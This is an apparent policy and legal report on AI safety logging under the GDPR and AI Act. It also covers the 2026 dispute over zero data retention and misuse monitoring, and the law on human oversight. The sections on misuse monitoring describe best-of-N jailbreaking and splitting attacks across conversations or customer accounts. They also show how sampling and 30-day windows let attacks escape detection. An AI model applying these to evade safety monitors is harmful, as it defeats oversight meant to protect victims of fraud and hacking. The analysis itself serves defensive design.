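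Article 4a of the AI Act, the Omnibus exception for finding and correcting bias, fills part of this gap. It treats such checks as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which Article 9 of the GDPR allows exceptions in law. Deployers can rely on it only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, which clearly includes discrimination in hiring.

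A firm can't rely on the article to keep a general log of applicants' ethnicity. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, it must use technical means to limit reuse of the data and explain in its GDPR records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do. In a January 2026 opinion, the privacy regulators recommended that the use of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly circumscribed, National Law Review reported. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for deployers too.

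The firm should start with artificial CVs, submitting the same CV under a typically German name and a typically Turkish one and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, it has found a fault without using anyone's real ethnicity. If the scores match, the assistant may still penalise something more common in one group, such as a foreign degree, and measuring the effect on real applicants may then require their real ethnicity data. Guessing ethnicity from names would be a bad substitute, because it creates new sensitive data, some of it wrong.

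Age and sex are not on the Article 9 list, so the firm needs an ordinary lawful basis, but not Article 4a, to check whether older applicants score lower.

It is unclear whether the article's ban on access by other parties covers a vendor that hosts the data for the firm. Until a court or regulator decides, the firm is safer running the check on its own systems and keeping only the totals.

### Impact assessment and transfers abroad

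A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. The GDPR requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to be high-risk, including systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. Ranking job applicants very probably qualifies. The assessment should treat the log as a separate risk, because a leak could expose every applicant's data even if the assistant's scores are fair. If the firm cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the data.

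Sending the log outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) requires a further legal mechanism, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. The Commission adopted such a decision for certified US companies in 2023, but the Court of Justice struck down the two earlier US decisions in 2015 and 2020. A transfer also occurs when a vendor's support engineer in San Francisco reads a German log that stays on a server in Frankfurt. The firm can avoid most of the problem by storing German logs in the EU and giving support staff abroad only error codes and version numbers.

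### Requests from applicants

An applicant may ask for a copy of their personal data, and the firm normally has one month to respond. The copy should include the score and the recruiter's notes about the applicant as well as the CV. The firm can't refuse on the ground that the applicant may use the answer to prepare a lawsuit. If software alone made the decision, Article 22 adds further rights.

In the 2023 *Pankki S* case, about access to a Finnish bank's logs, the Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data. He was entitled to their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' own rights into account. The hiring firm can therefore usually tell a rejected applicant that a recruiter opened their file on 3 May to review the ranking, without naming the recruiter.

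Applicants can also ask the firm to erase their data, for example once it no longer needs the data. The firm may refuse to erase log data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. Before December 2027 it can't use the first exception for its AI Act log, for the same reason that it can't use legal obligation as its basis. The second exception covers only data relevant to a realistic claim. That would include a rejected applicant's score, but probably not a second copy of their CV on a developer's laptop.

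### Staff in the log

The log also contains data about recruiters, so the German works council has a right of co-determination over it under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. Courts apply this right whether or not the employer intends to monitor anyone. If the firm and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

The council's veto depends partly on whether the employer can access the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court found no means of monitoring, because employees used private accounts in a browser and the employer could not see what they did there. The hiring firm, by contrast, can see which files each recruiter opened and for how long. A company that lets staff use AI without any safety log may therefore avoid the council's veto on this point.

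An agreement with the council does not make excessive monitoring lawful. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that workplace agreements on employee data must comply with the GDPR's general principles, and that national courts can review them fully. A sensible agreement would replace recruiters' names with numbers and let two people, one chosen by the council, jointly reveal a name when an applicant complains. If the agreement forbade identifying recruiters at all, the log would no longer show who had the authority to overrule the assistant.

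### What the technical remedies achieve

*Pseudonymisation* replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately. It makes accidental exposure less likely, but the data remain personal for anyone who has the key. The important ruling is *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It had hired the advisory firm Deloitte to assess whether the shareholders and creditors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency (Chiara, 2025), and it sent Deloitte some of the comments with codes in place of names.

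The Court held that such data are not personal "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). They can cease to be personal for the recipient (Wery, 2025, *Pseudonymisation*), depending on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people. The agency still had to tell people about the recipient when it collected their data, because the data were personal from the agency's point of view.

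Under the ruling, the GDPR still applies to the hiring firm because it holds the key. The ruling might help a vendor that receives only "application 4817, score 41, model version 6". It will rarely help a vendor that receives the CV text, since a list of employers and dates often identifies someone without a name. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 build on the ruling and were open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

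Hashes need similar caution. There are about ten billion possible German mobile numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can compute more than a billion simple hashes a second, so it could find the number behind a hash by trying them all in under ten seconds. The firm should include a secret key in the hash calculation, store the key elsewhere, and destroy the key when it deletes the underlying data.

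*Evidence of re-identification.* In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters identified one woman from her searches. Prompts to an AI assistant are often longer and more revealing than search queries. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This figure comes from a statistical model, and an attacker would still need other information that connects the attributes to a name. For CVs, that information is often easy to find because many people publish their employment history online. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies pseudonymise or aggregate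 it.

*Separate storage* puts the text in one database and the scores, times and versions in another, with different permissions. An engineer can then check whether average scores have changed without opening any CVs. The protection is lost if the same administrator account can read both databases, or if error messages copy parts of the prompt into the database that holds the scores.

*Sampling* means keeping the full text of only some applications. Suppose the firm keeps a random 2%, or 200 of its 10,000 monthly applications. If a fault affects one application in a hundred, there is about a 13% chance (0.99^200) that the sample contains no example of it. If the fault affects one in a thousand, the chance is 82%. The firm could also keep the text of every application that its software flags, but software misses many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services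 in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sampling works well for measuring common faults but poorly for handling complaints, because the firm would no longer have the text for 98% of complainants.

*Access control* limits who can open the log, and recording each viewing discourages staff from opening it out of curiosity. Neither measure removes data the firm should not have kept. The record of viewings is also personal data about staff, so it needs a deletion date and must be covered in the works agreement.

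*Cryptographic erasure* means encrypting data and later destroying the key. It is useful for backups and write-once storage, where deleting a single file may be impossible. To erase one applicant's data without affecting the others, the firm needs a separate key for each application. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 10,000 applications a month take up 320 kilobytes. The method fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup or if someone has exported the readable text. The GDPR does not specify whether this method counts as erasure. There is a good argument that it does when nobody can recover the key, but a firm should also delete the encrypted file whenever it can.

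### A retention schedule for the hiring log

In Germany, much of the schedule depends on the deadlines for discrimination claims. A rejected applicant has traditionally had two months to make a claim to the employer, and three months from that claim to sue. Adding one month for court papers to arrive gives six months from the rejection. If legislators lengthen either deadline, the firm should lengthen this period too.

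| Data | German applications | Californian applications |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Six months after that applicant's rejection | Four years |
| Numbered CV text, prompt and output | Six months after the recruitment ends | Four years |
| Score, versions, times, decision and recruiter's number | Six months after the recruitment ends | Four years |
| Ethnicity data for a bias check | Until the bias is corrected, and three months at most | Set separately, with legal advice |
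| Record of who opened the log | One year | Four years if part of the application record, otherwise one |
| Documents in a live dispute | Until the dispute ends | Until the dispute ends, if later than four years |
| Statistics that identify nobody | Five years | Five years |

The German periods are a proposal, and a regulator could disagree with them. The firm keeps the numbered records until after the whole recruitment because someone rejected in the last round may need to compare their treatment with that of earlier applicants. It keeps access records for one year because misuse of access is often discovered late. It can keep statistics for five years to detect slow changes in scores, provided it merges or leaves out groups so small that a figure would reveal an individual. When the firm hires someone, it moves the relevant documents to the personnel file, which has its own rules. A court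 order or litigation hold can suspend deletion.

In one example, the assistant scores an applicant on 10 January 2028, a recruiter rejects the applicant on 20 January, and the firm fills the vacancy on 10 September. If the firm counted the AI Act's six-month minimum from the score, it could delete the entry on 10 July, two months before the recruitment ended. Under the schedule, it deletes the applicant's contact details on 20 July 2028 and the numbered record on 10 March 2029. For a Californian application, the firm would have to keep the record until at least 20 January 2032.

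No single worldwide retention period works for both California and Germany. Six months would break California's rule, and four years would keep most German applications long after the firm had any use for them. California's privacy statute also limits retention to what is reasonably necessary, but four years meets that limit because the state's own rule requires it. The log therefore needs a field for the law that applies, and the vendor's software must be able to delete records by that field, which a firm should check before buying it.

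The hardest case is someone in Berlin who applies through the German office for a job in California. The four-year rule may apply to the application, but it is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR because it does not come from EU or member state law. The firm would have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying Californian law. According to National Law Review's summary, the EDPB accepted such an interest in its 2024 draft for answering requests from foreign authorities, particularly when a refusal could lead to sanctions. Extending that to a retention rule is plausible but untested. The firm should at least block recruiters' access to these records after the German period ends.

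### Does the GDPR obstruct safety logging?

The argument that data protection law hinders safety logging is strongest for failures nobody expected. Sidhu and colleagues explain that investigators need to know how users interacted with a system, what its agents did and which permissions changed. A company can't always predict which of these details will matter, but data minimisation means deciding before the failure happens. The rules on sensitive data are another obstacle because nobody can fully predict what a user will type. A cautious small company may therefore log only what the law requires.

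Almost every useful field in the hiring log easily passes the three-step test. Version numbers, timestamps and links between scores and decisions are far more valuable to an investigator than a second copy of the CV, and much easier to justify. To apply the test, a company also has to decide what the log is for, which it needs to do anyway to design a good one. A large store of readable prompts endangers users if it leaks.

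For structured records of events, the GDPR mostly requires what good engineering would require anyway. But it is a real obstacle to keeping free text that may contain sensitive data, and to long-term research on identifiable individuals. Regulators could make it easier to keep free text by saying when a company may do so to investigate faults. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. IAPP (2026) reported in June that a draft could come soon and that the final version might follow by the end of the year.

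### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission published the AI Omnibus and a separate bill to amend the GDPR, generally called the Digital Omnibus. Only the AI Omnibus has become law. According to Rijo, the Digital Omnibus would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the particular organisation could reasonably identify someone. It would also have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, allowed leftover sensitive data in training sets, and let companies refuse or charge for abusive access requests.

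On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that they would allow AI training under legitimate interests, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

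The Council's position on the bill has critics on both sides. The privacy group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), while the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplification.

The bill would probably change less for safety logs than this argument implies. Companies can already rely on legitimate interests to keep a well-designed log, and an exception for sensitive data in training sets would not obviously cover text kept to investigate faults. The hiring firm should therefore design its log to comply with the current GDPR.

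## Monitoring use for misuse when customers want nothing stored

A company that runs an AI model wants to keep prompts and outputs long enough to notice if a customer, or a thief with a customer's password, is using the model for fraud or hacking. Many business customers have negotiated zero data retention and want the company to keep nothing. In 2026 the developers Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about this, then arrived at similar technical designs.

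### Why single checks miss some misuse

Model companies check requests with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. A classifier can score a request as it arrives and keep no copy, so it works under zero data retention. It often catches someone who openly asks for ransomware but is much worse at catching someone who splits the work across conversations. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and either question could come from an honest security engineer.

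Another method is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.995^500). A classifier cannot connect the 500 messages without stored text, but an hour of stored text makes the repetition obvious.

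Real attacks also run across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that want to do the monitoring, but the basic argument is sound. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. It is less clear how much it needs to store, for how long, and on whose computers.

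### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention contracts have exceptions. Anthropic may still store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that its staff can review and report them. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it.

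Zero data retention also binds only the model company. Brokers and the hiring firm must still keep records by law, so a customer that buys zero data retention and keeps no records itself may be breaking the law.

### Why regulated customers object

Hospitals, banks and law firms all handle information that belongs to someone else, and the law restricts whom they may show it to.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may let an outside company handle patient information only under a business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the company may do with the information and requires the company to protect it and report breaches. The model company needs such an agreement even if it stores nothing, because it receives patient information in order to answer queries. Federal guidance from 2016 applies the same rule to a cloud company that holds only encrypted records and has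 no decryption key.

HIPAA does not forbid a model company to store prompts for 30 days. Anthropic lets customers with an agreement use its most capable models through its HIPAA-ready programming interface, with retention on. For its coding tool, the agreement covers those models only if zero data retention is off. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* likewise lists the company's programming interface "with Modified Retention". Buying a business plan is not enough, however. Anthropic says the account owner on Claude Enterprise also has to activate HIPAA compliance and accept the agreement.

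The GDPR has no general ban on a justified 30-day log. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that regulated firms could not adopt models with retention because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy frameworks. The hospital's objection is mostly practical. Every extra copy of the data can be breached, and the hospital may then have to notify thousands of patients.

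Lawyers have a stricter duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that they need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime for a lawyer or doctor to reveal a secret, but allows them to use outside service providers who need the information and are bound to secrecy. That exception is hard to apply to a reviewer at a model company who reads a flagged contract, because the review serves the company and not the client.

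For banks, the main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier stores and processes data, and to give the bank audit rights when the service supports a critical function. US banking regulators restrict the sharing of examiners' findings, which a bank employee could paste into a prompt. Some countries also have data-residency rules. India's central bank, for example, has since 2018 required payment companies to store payment data only in India.

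Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies also said they have to notify their own customers and change contracts each time they add a supplier that stores data. They accepted that a person should look at alerts, but wanted it to be one of their own staff, already cleared to see legally privileged or non-public material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group set out what a large bank would need, including who holds the keys and when a human may look.

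Most of these rules govern who can see the data, what they may do with it and where it is stored. Few require that no copy exist, so a compromise was possible.

### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company had to keep prompts and outputs from both for at least 30 days on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Customers with zero data retention could keep using older models, but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

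Under those terms, software reviews the stored text, and Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default. A small set of approved reviewers can see it through a controlled process, for example after the software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company may keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Anthropic's help page explains why the company needs to look at many requests together, but not why it chose 30 days. An attacker who spread the work over three months would escape part of the check.

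Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it didn't want to expose its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic described the rule as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

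OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. The next day, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas wrote on X that the company was also building automated monitoring for data on customers' own infrastructure, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready.

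Anthropic's retention rule is still the default, although some reports described the temporary exception as Anthropic dropping the rule. Anthropic extended the rule to the 5.1 models on 31 August and to the 5.2 models on 9 November. The exception covers eligible customers' internal business applications on the Fable models but not on Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

Both new systems are now available to some customers. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by 24 November. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. OpenAI began a phased rollout of its system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by the consultancy Convective.

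OpenAI's promise is also limited, because it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers after telling them in writing. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it.

### How the designs work

*Provider-held logs* are the simplest arrangement, and the one Anthropic introduced in June. The model company stores each prompt and output, scans them with software, and sends suspicious cases to its own reviewers. The reviewers can read the text, so they can distinguish misuse from legitimate work that looks similar. The company can also compare accounts belonging to different customers, which matters when one attacker uses stolen passwords from several firms. But customers have to trust the company's staff and security, and a court can order the company to hand over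 whatever it has stored.

*Customer-held logs with automated checks* move the text to the customer's own cloud storage. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can control the encryption keys, the access rules and the record of who opened what. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or signs of stolen passwords. When the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates using its own copy of the text. Pogorelec reports that for customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stay in its environment.

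Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives limited information about customers' interactions. According to Convective's account of the technical guide, the system stores an interaction if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the text and saves it in the customer's storage for 30 days, during which the customer must not delete it. OpenAI keeps an index and learns the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

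| | Provider-held logs | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | Private Safety Processing, with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | The provider's software and approved reviewers | The customer's staff; software run by Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's staff; OpenAI's software |
| What it can detect | Patterns across requests, accounts and customers | Patterns across a customer's requests and accounts | Patterns among related interactions, limited by what the system stores |
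| Who reviews alerts | The provider | The customer | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Who is responsible for the stored text | Mainly the provider | Mainly the customer | Mainly the customer |

In both newer designs, software written by the model company still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data is different from a promise that the company's systems cannot. It also found in early September that neither company had published an independent audit. Anthropic's announcement includes many endorsements from customers, several of whom helped design the system, but no figures for how many attacks the system catches.

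### How customer-held monitoring can fail

Customer review does not work when the customer is the attacker, because a criminal group with a front company would receive the alert and ignore it. Restricting the scheme to vetted organisations helps, as does a signal that lets the provider close an account without seeing the text. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers on its temporary zero-retention terms.

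An attack spread across several customers is harder to handle. If a thief uses ten firms' accounts for ten stages of an attack, each firm's storage holds a record of only one stage, which looks harmless. Anthropic argues that detection needs data from different accounts, but does not explain in its announcement how the software would connect accounts at separate companies.

Sampling can also miss short attacks. If a policy stores 2% of the requests that no classifier refers, an attack of five harmless-looking requests has a 90% chance of leaving nothing in storage (0.98^5). An attack of 300 such requests will almost certainly leave something.

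The customer also needs people to read the alerts. If a bank's staff make 500,000 requests a month and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, the bank has 50 false alarms to investigate. A large bank can do that easily, but a small clinic may have nobody assigned to do it, and its alerts could sit unread until they expire.

### Who is legally responsible

Moving the log to the customer's storage makes the customer responsible for securing it, limiting access and deleting it on time, but it does not remove all of the model company's responsibility. If the company decides what counts as misuse and makes the scanning a condition of service, it may be a joint controller under the GDPR, sharing responsibility with the customer. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that joint controllers do not all need access to the data, so the company's inability to see the log improves security but is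 not a complete legal defence.

The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk also stay the same wherever the logs are stored. A provider that knows only "cyber misuse, high severity" may not know enough to write a useful incident report, and OpenAI's design lets the customer decide whether to share more. A contract should require the customer to preserve the text after a severe alert and give the provider the facts it needs for a report.

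These contracts treat the account holder as the customer, which in the hiring example is the software vendor. If the vendor's assistant runs on Fable 5.2 under the standard terms, Anthropic or a cloud company will store the text of every CV for at least 30 days, even if the vendor promised the hiring firm that it stores nothing itself. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the CVs could be kept in the vendor's cloud storage, still outside the firm's control. The firm needs written retention terms from every company in the chain. Whichever design the vendor uses, a 30-day monitoring store cannot replace the log that the AI Act will require to be kept for at least six months.

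### The US Wiretap Act

Communications-secrecy laws can make monitoring unlawful even if nobody stores anything. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of an electronic communication, and courts can award victims $10,000 or more. Most courts hold that the Act covers only interception that happens while the message is in transit.

A company that runs its own chatbot has a strong defence, because it is a party to the conversation. Federal law lets a party record a conversation, or consent to someone else recording it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. When a business puts another company's model behind its chat window, the business is the party and can consent to the recording. An AI tool that reads e-mail between two other people needs the consent of at least one of them.

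The Act also has a provider exception, which lets a communications provider intercept messages as a necessary part of delivering the service or protecting its own rights and property. Scanning for people attacking the provider's systems fits this exception well. Scanning to protect a stranger from fraud fits less well, and scanning to train a new product hardly fits at all. It is uncertain whether a chatbot company counts as a communications provider under the Act, so consent in the terms of service is a safer basis for scanning.

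Automation is not in itself a defence. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that Google had violated the Act by having software scan Gmail messages for advertising purposes. A human who later opens a stored conversation creates less risk under this statute than software that reads it in transit, because the human intercepts nothing. The Stored Communications Act governs access to stored messages, and it lets the provider of a communications service look at what it stores. For voice calls, companies offering telephone-type services to the public may not listen in at random except for quality checks. This limit could apply to human sampling of calls handled by an AI agent, but not of text chats.

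### California's Invasion of Privacy Act

California requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. Its Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, but plaintiffs now use it against websites with chat tools, partly because they can seek $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. If 2,000 Californian applicants used a recruitment chatbot unlawfully connected to a third party, the claim could reach $10 million.

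The business running the chat is a party to the conversation, so it cannot eavesdrop on it. Most of the lawsuits therefore argue that its software supplier is an outsider and that the business helped the supplier listen. Courts disagree about when a supplier counts as an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge treated the supplier as a tool, like a tape recorder, because it did not use the data for itself. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned AI software for customer-service calls, another judge let the case proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its models. The judge held that this was enough at that stage, whether or not Google had done so.

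Under the *Ambriz* approach, a model company that holds readable logs for its own misuse checks is easier to portray as an outsider. A contract that forbids training helps, but encryption with keys the company does not hold is better evidence because it limits what the company can do. The newer monitoring designs reduce the risk but do not remove it, because the company's software still analyses the text.

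Claimants also have to prove unlawful interception. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the shoe company Converse, whose website chat ran on Salesforce software, because the customer lacked evidence of it. One part of the California statute covers reading a message, or trying to, while it is in transit, and judges have disagreed about whether processing by software counts as "reading". Human review clearly does, but it normally happens after the message has arrived. Another part prohibits recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, so storing a log can itself be a violation. Courts have often found that people who type into an online chat cannot expect it to go unrecorded, which weakens such claims for text but not for phone calls.

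The practical approach is to ask for consent before the conversation starts. A hiring chatbot should display a notice above the text box explaining that an AI company processes the applicant's messages and that software, and sometimes people, may review them for misuse. It should then record the applicant's agreement. A link to a privacy policy at the bottom of the page is a weaker way to get consent, and a notice that appears after the first message comes too late to cover that message.

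### EU rules on confidential communications

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to ban anyone except the users from listening to, storing or monitoring communications over public networks and services, unless the users concerned consent or a law authorises it. Technical storage needed to transmit the message is also allowed. The ban covers automated scanning as well as human reading, and it has no general exception for detecting misuse.

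Since December 2020 the directive has also covered internet messaging and web-based e-mail. An ordinary chatbot probably falls outside these rules once a prompt arrives, because the user is writing to the company's machine, not to another person. The GDPR then governs the scanning and any human review. But if an assistant built into a messaging app scans a private chat between two people for signs of fraud, the consent of the person who switched it on does not clearly cover the other person.

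The best-known exception concerns child sexual abuse material. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 temporarily allowed messaging and e-mail services to scan for such material and for attempts to groom children. It made scanning voluntary, excluded audio, and required the least intrusive technology available. In 2024, legislators extended the permission until 3 April 2026. A service that scans private messages after that date needs a later law renewing the permission or some other legal authority, because a good purpose does not by itself lift the ban. A stand-alone chatbot is probably not a messaging service, in which case it never needed this permission.

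As a safeguard, the regulation also required a person to confirm the suspicion before a service reported suspected grooming, or an image not previously identified as abuse, to the police. A service whose employees cannot open the text it monitors could not meet that condition without an exception like the one OpenAI makes for flagged images.

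## Human oversight that meets the law and works

Many laws on automated systems require a person to check what the software has done before it affects anyone. The AI Act requires that people be able to supervise a high-risk system as a whole. The GDPR test is whether a person took a real part in each decision. A company can meet one requirement and fail the other, and even if it meets both, its reviewers may miss most of the mistakes.

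### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended, is addressed to the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

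- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a person to approve every output, and it sets no minimum time for a review. For the hiring assistant, the vendor would have to explain what the scores are based on, let recruiters advance anyone regardless of score, and let the firm switch off scoring without losing applications.

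Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The AI Omnibus did not change this wording, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the July 2026 text. Support surely includes time, so even a well-trained recruiter with full authority lacks the necessary support if she has to clear 400 files in a morning. Both articles apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

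The Act has one stricter rule for remote biometric identification, under which a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. Separate verification matters because it makes a shared mistake less likely. If each person misses one false match in five and they work independently, both will miss about one in 25. If the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, that rate rises towards one in five. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can lead to detention.

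### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application is a standard example. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they don't object.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

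In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court reasoned that people would have no effective protection if the calculation did not count as a decision, because the bank that refused them could not explain the score.

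The Court did not define "draws strongly", and the hiring firm, unlike the bank, uses the vendor's software for its own decisions. But a recruiter who rejects everyone scoring below 50 adds no more to the decision than the bank did.

Two Amsterdam cases concern reviewers whose role was only nominal. Uber had removed drivers from its app on suspicion of fraud and said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, or what qualifications the employees had. The disagreement between the courts shows how hard it is to judge oversight from the outside. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' pay as solely automated decisions.

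In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covers Uber's failure to give drivers enough information. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes the deactivations as having had no human review, but an Uber spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that the company's policies include human reviews. Sterling also reports that the fine would be the second largest under the GDPR. Uber has appealed,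 so the decision is still not final six years after the French regulator received the complaint that started the case, which CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates to 2020.

### California, New York City and the United Kingdom

California's privacy agency has written regulations on automated decision-making under the state's privacy statute, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more useful than the GDPR's word "solely" because a company can turn each element into an instruction to staff.

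A company covered by the California rules must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and usually let them opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out for hiring if the tool only assesses the applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose, and does not unlawfully discriminate.

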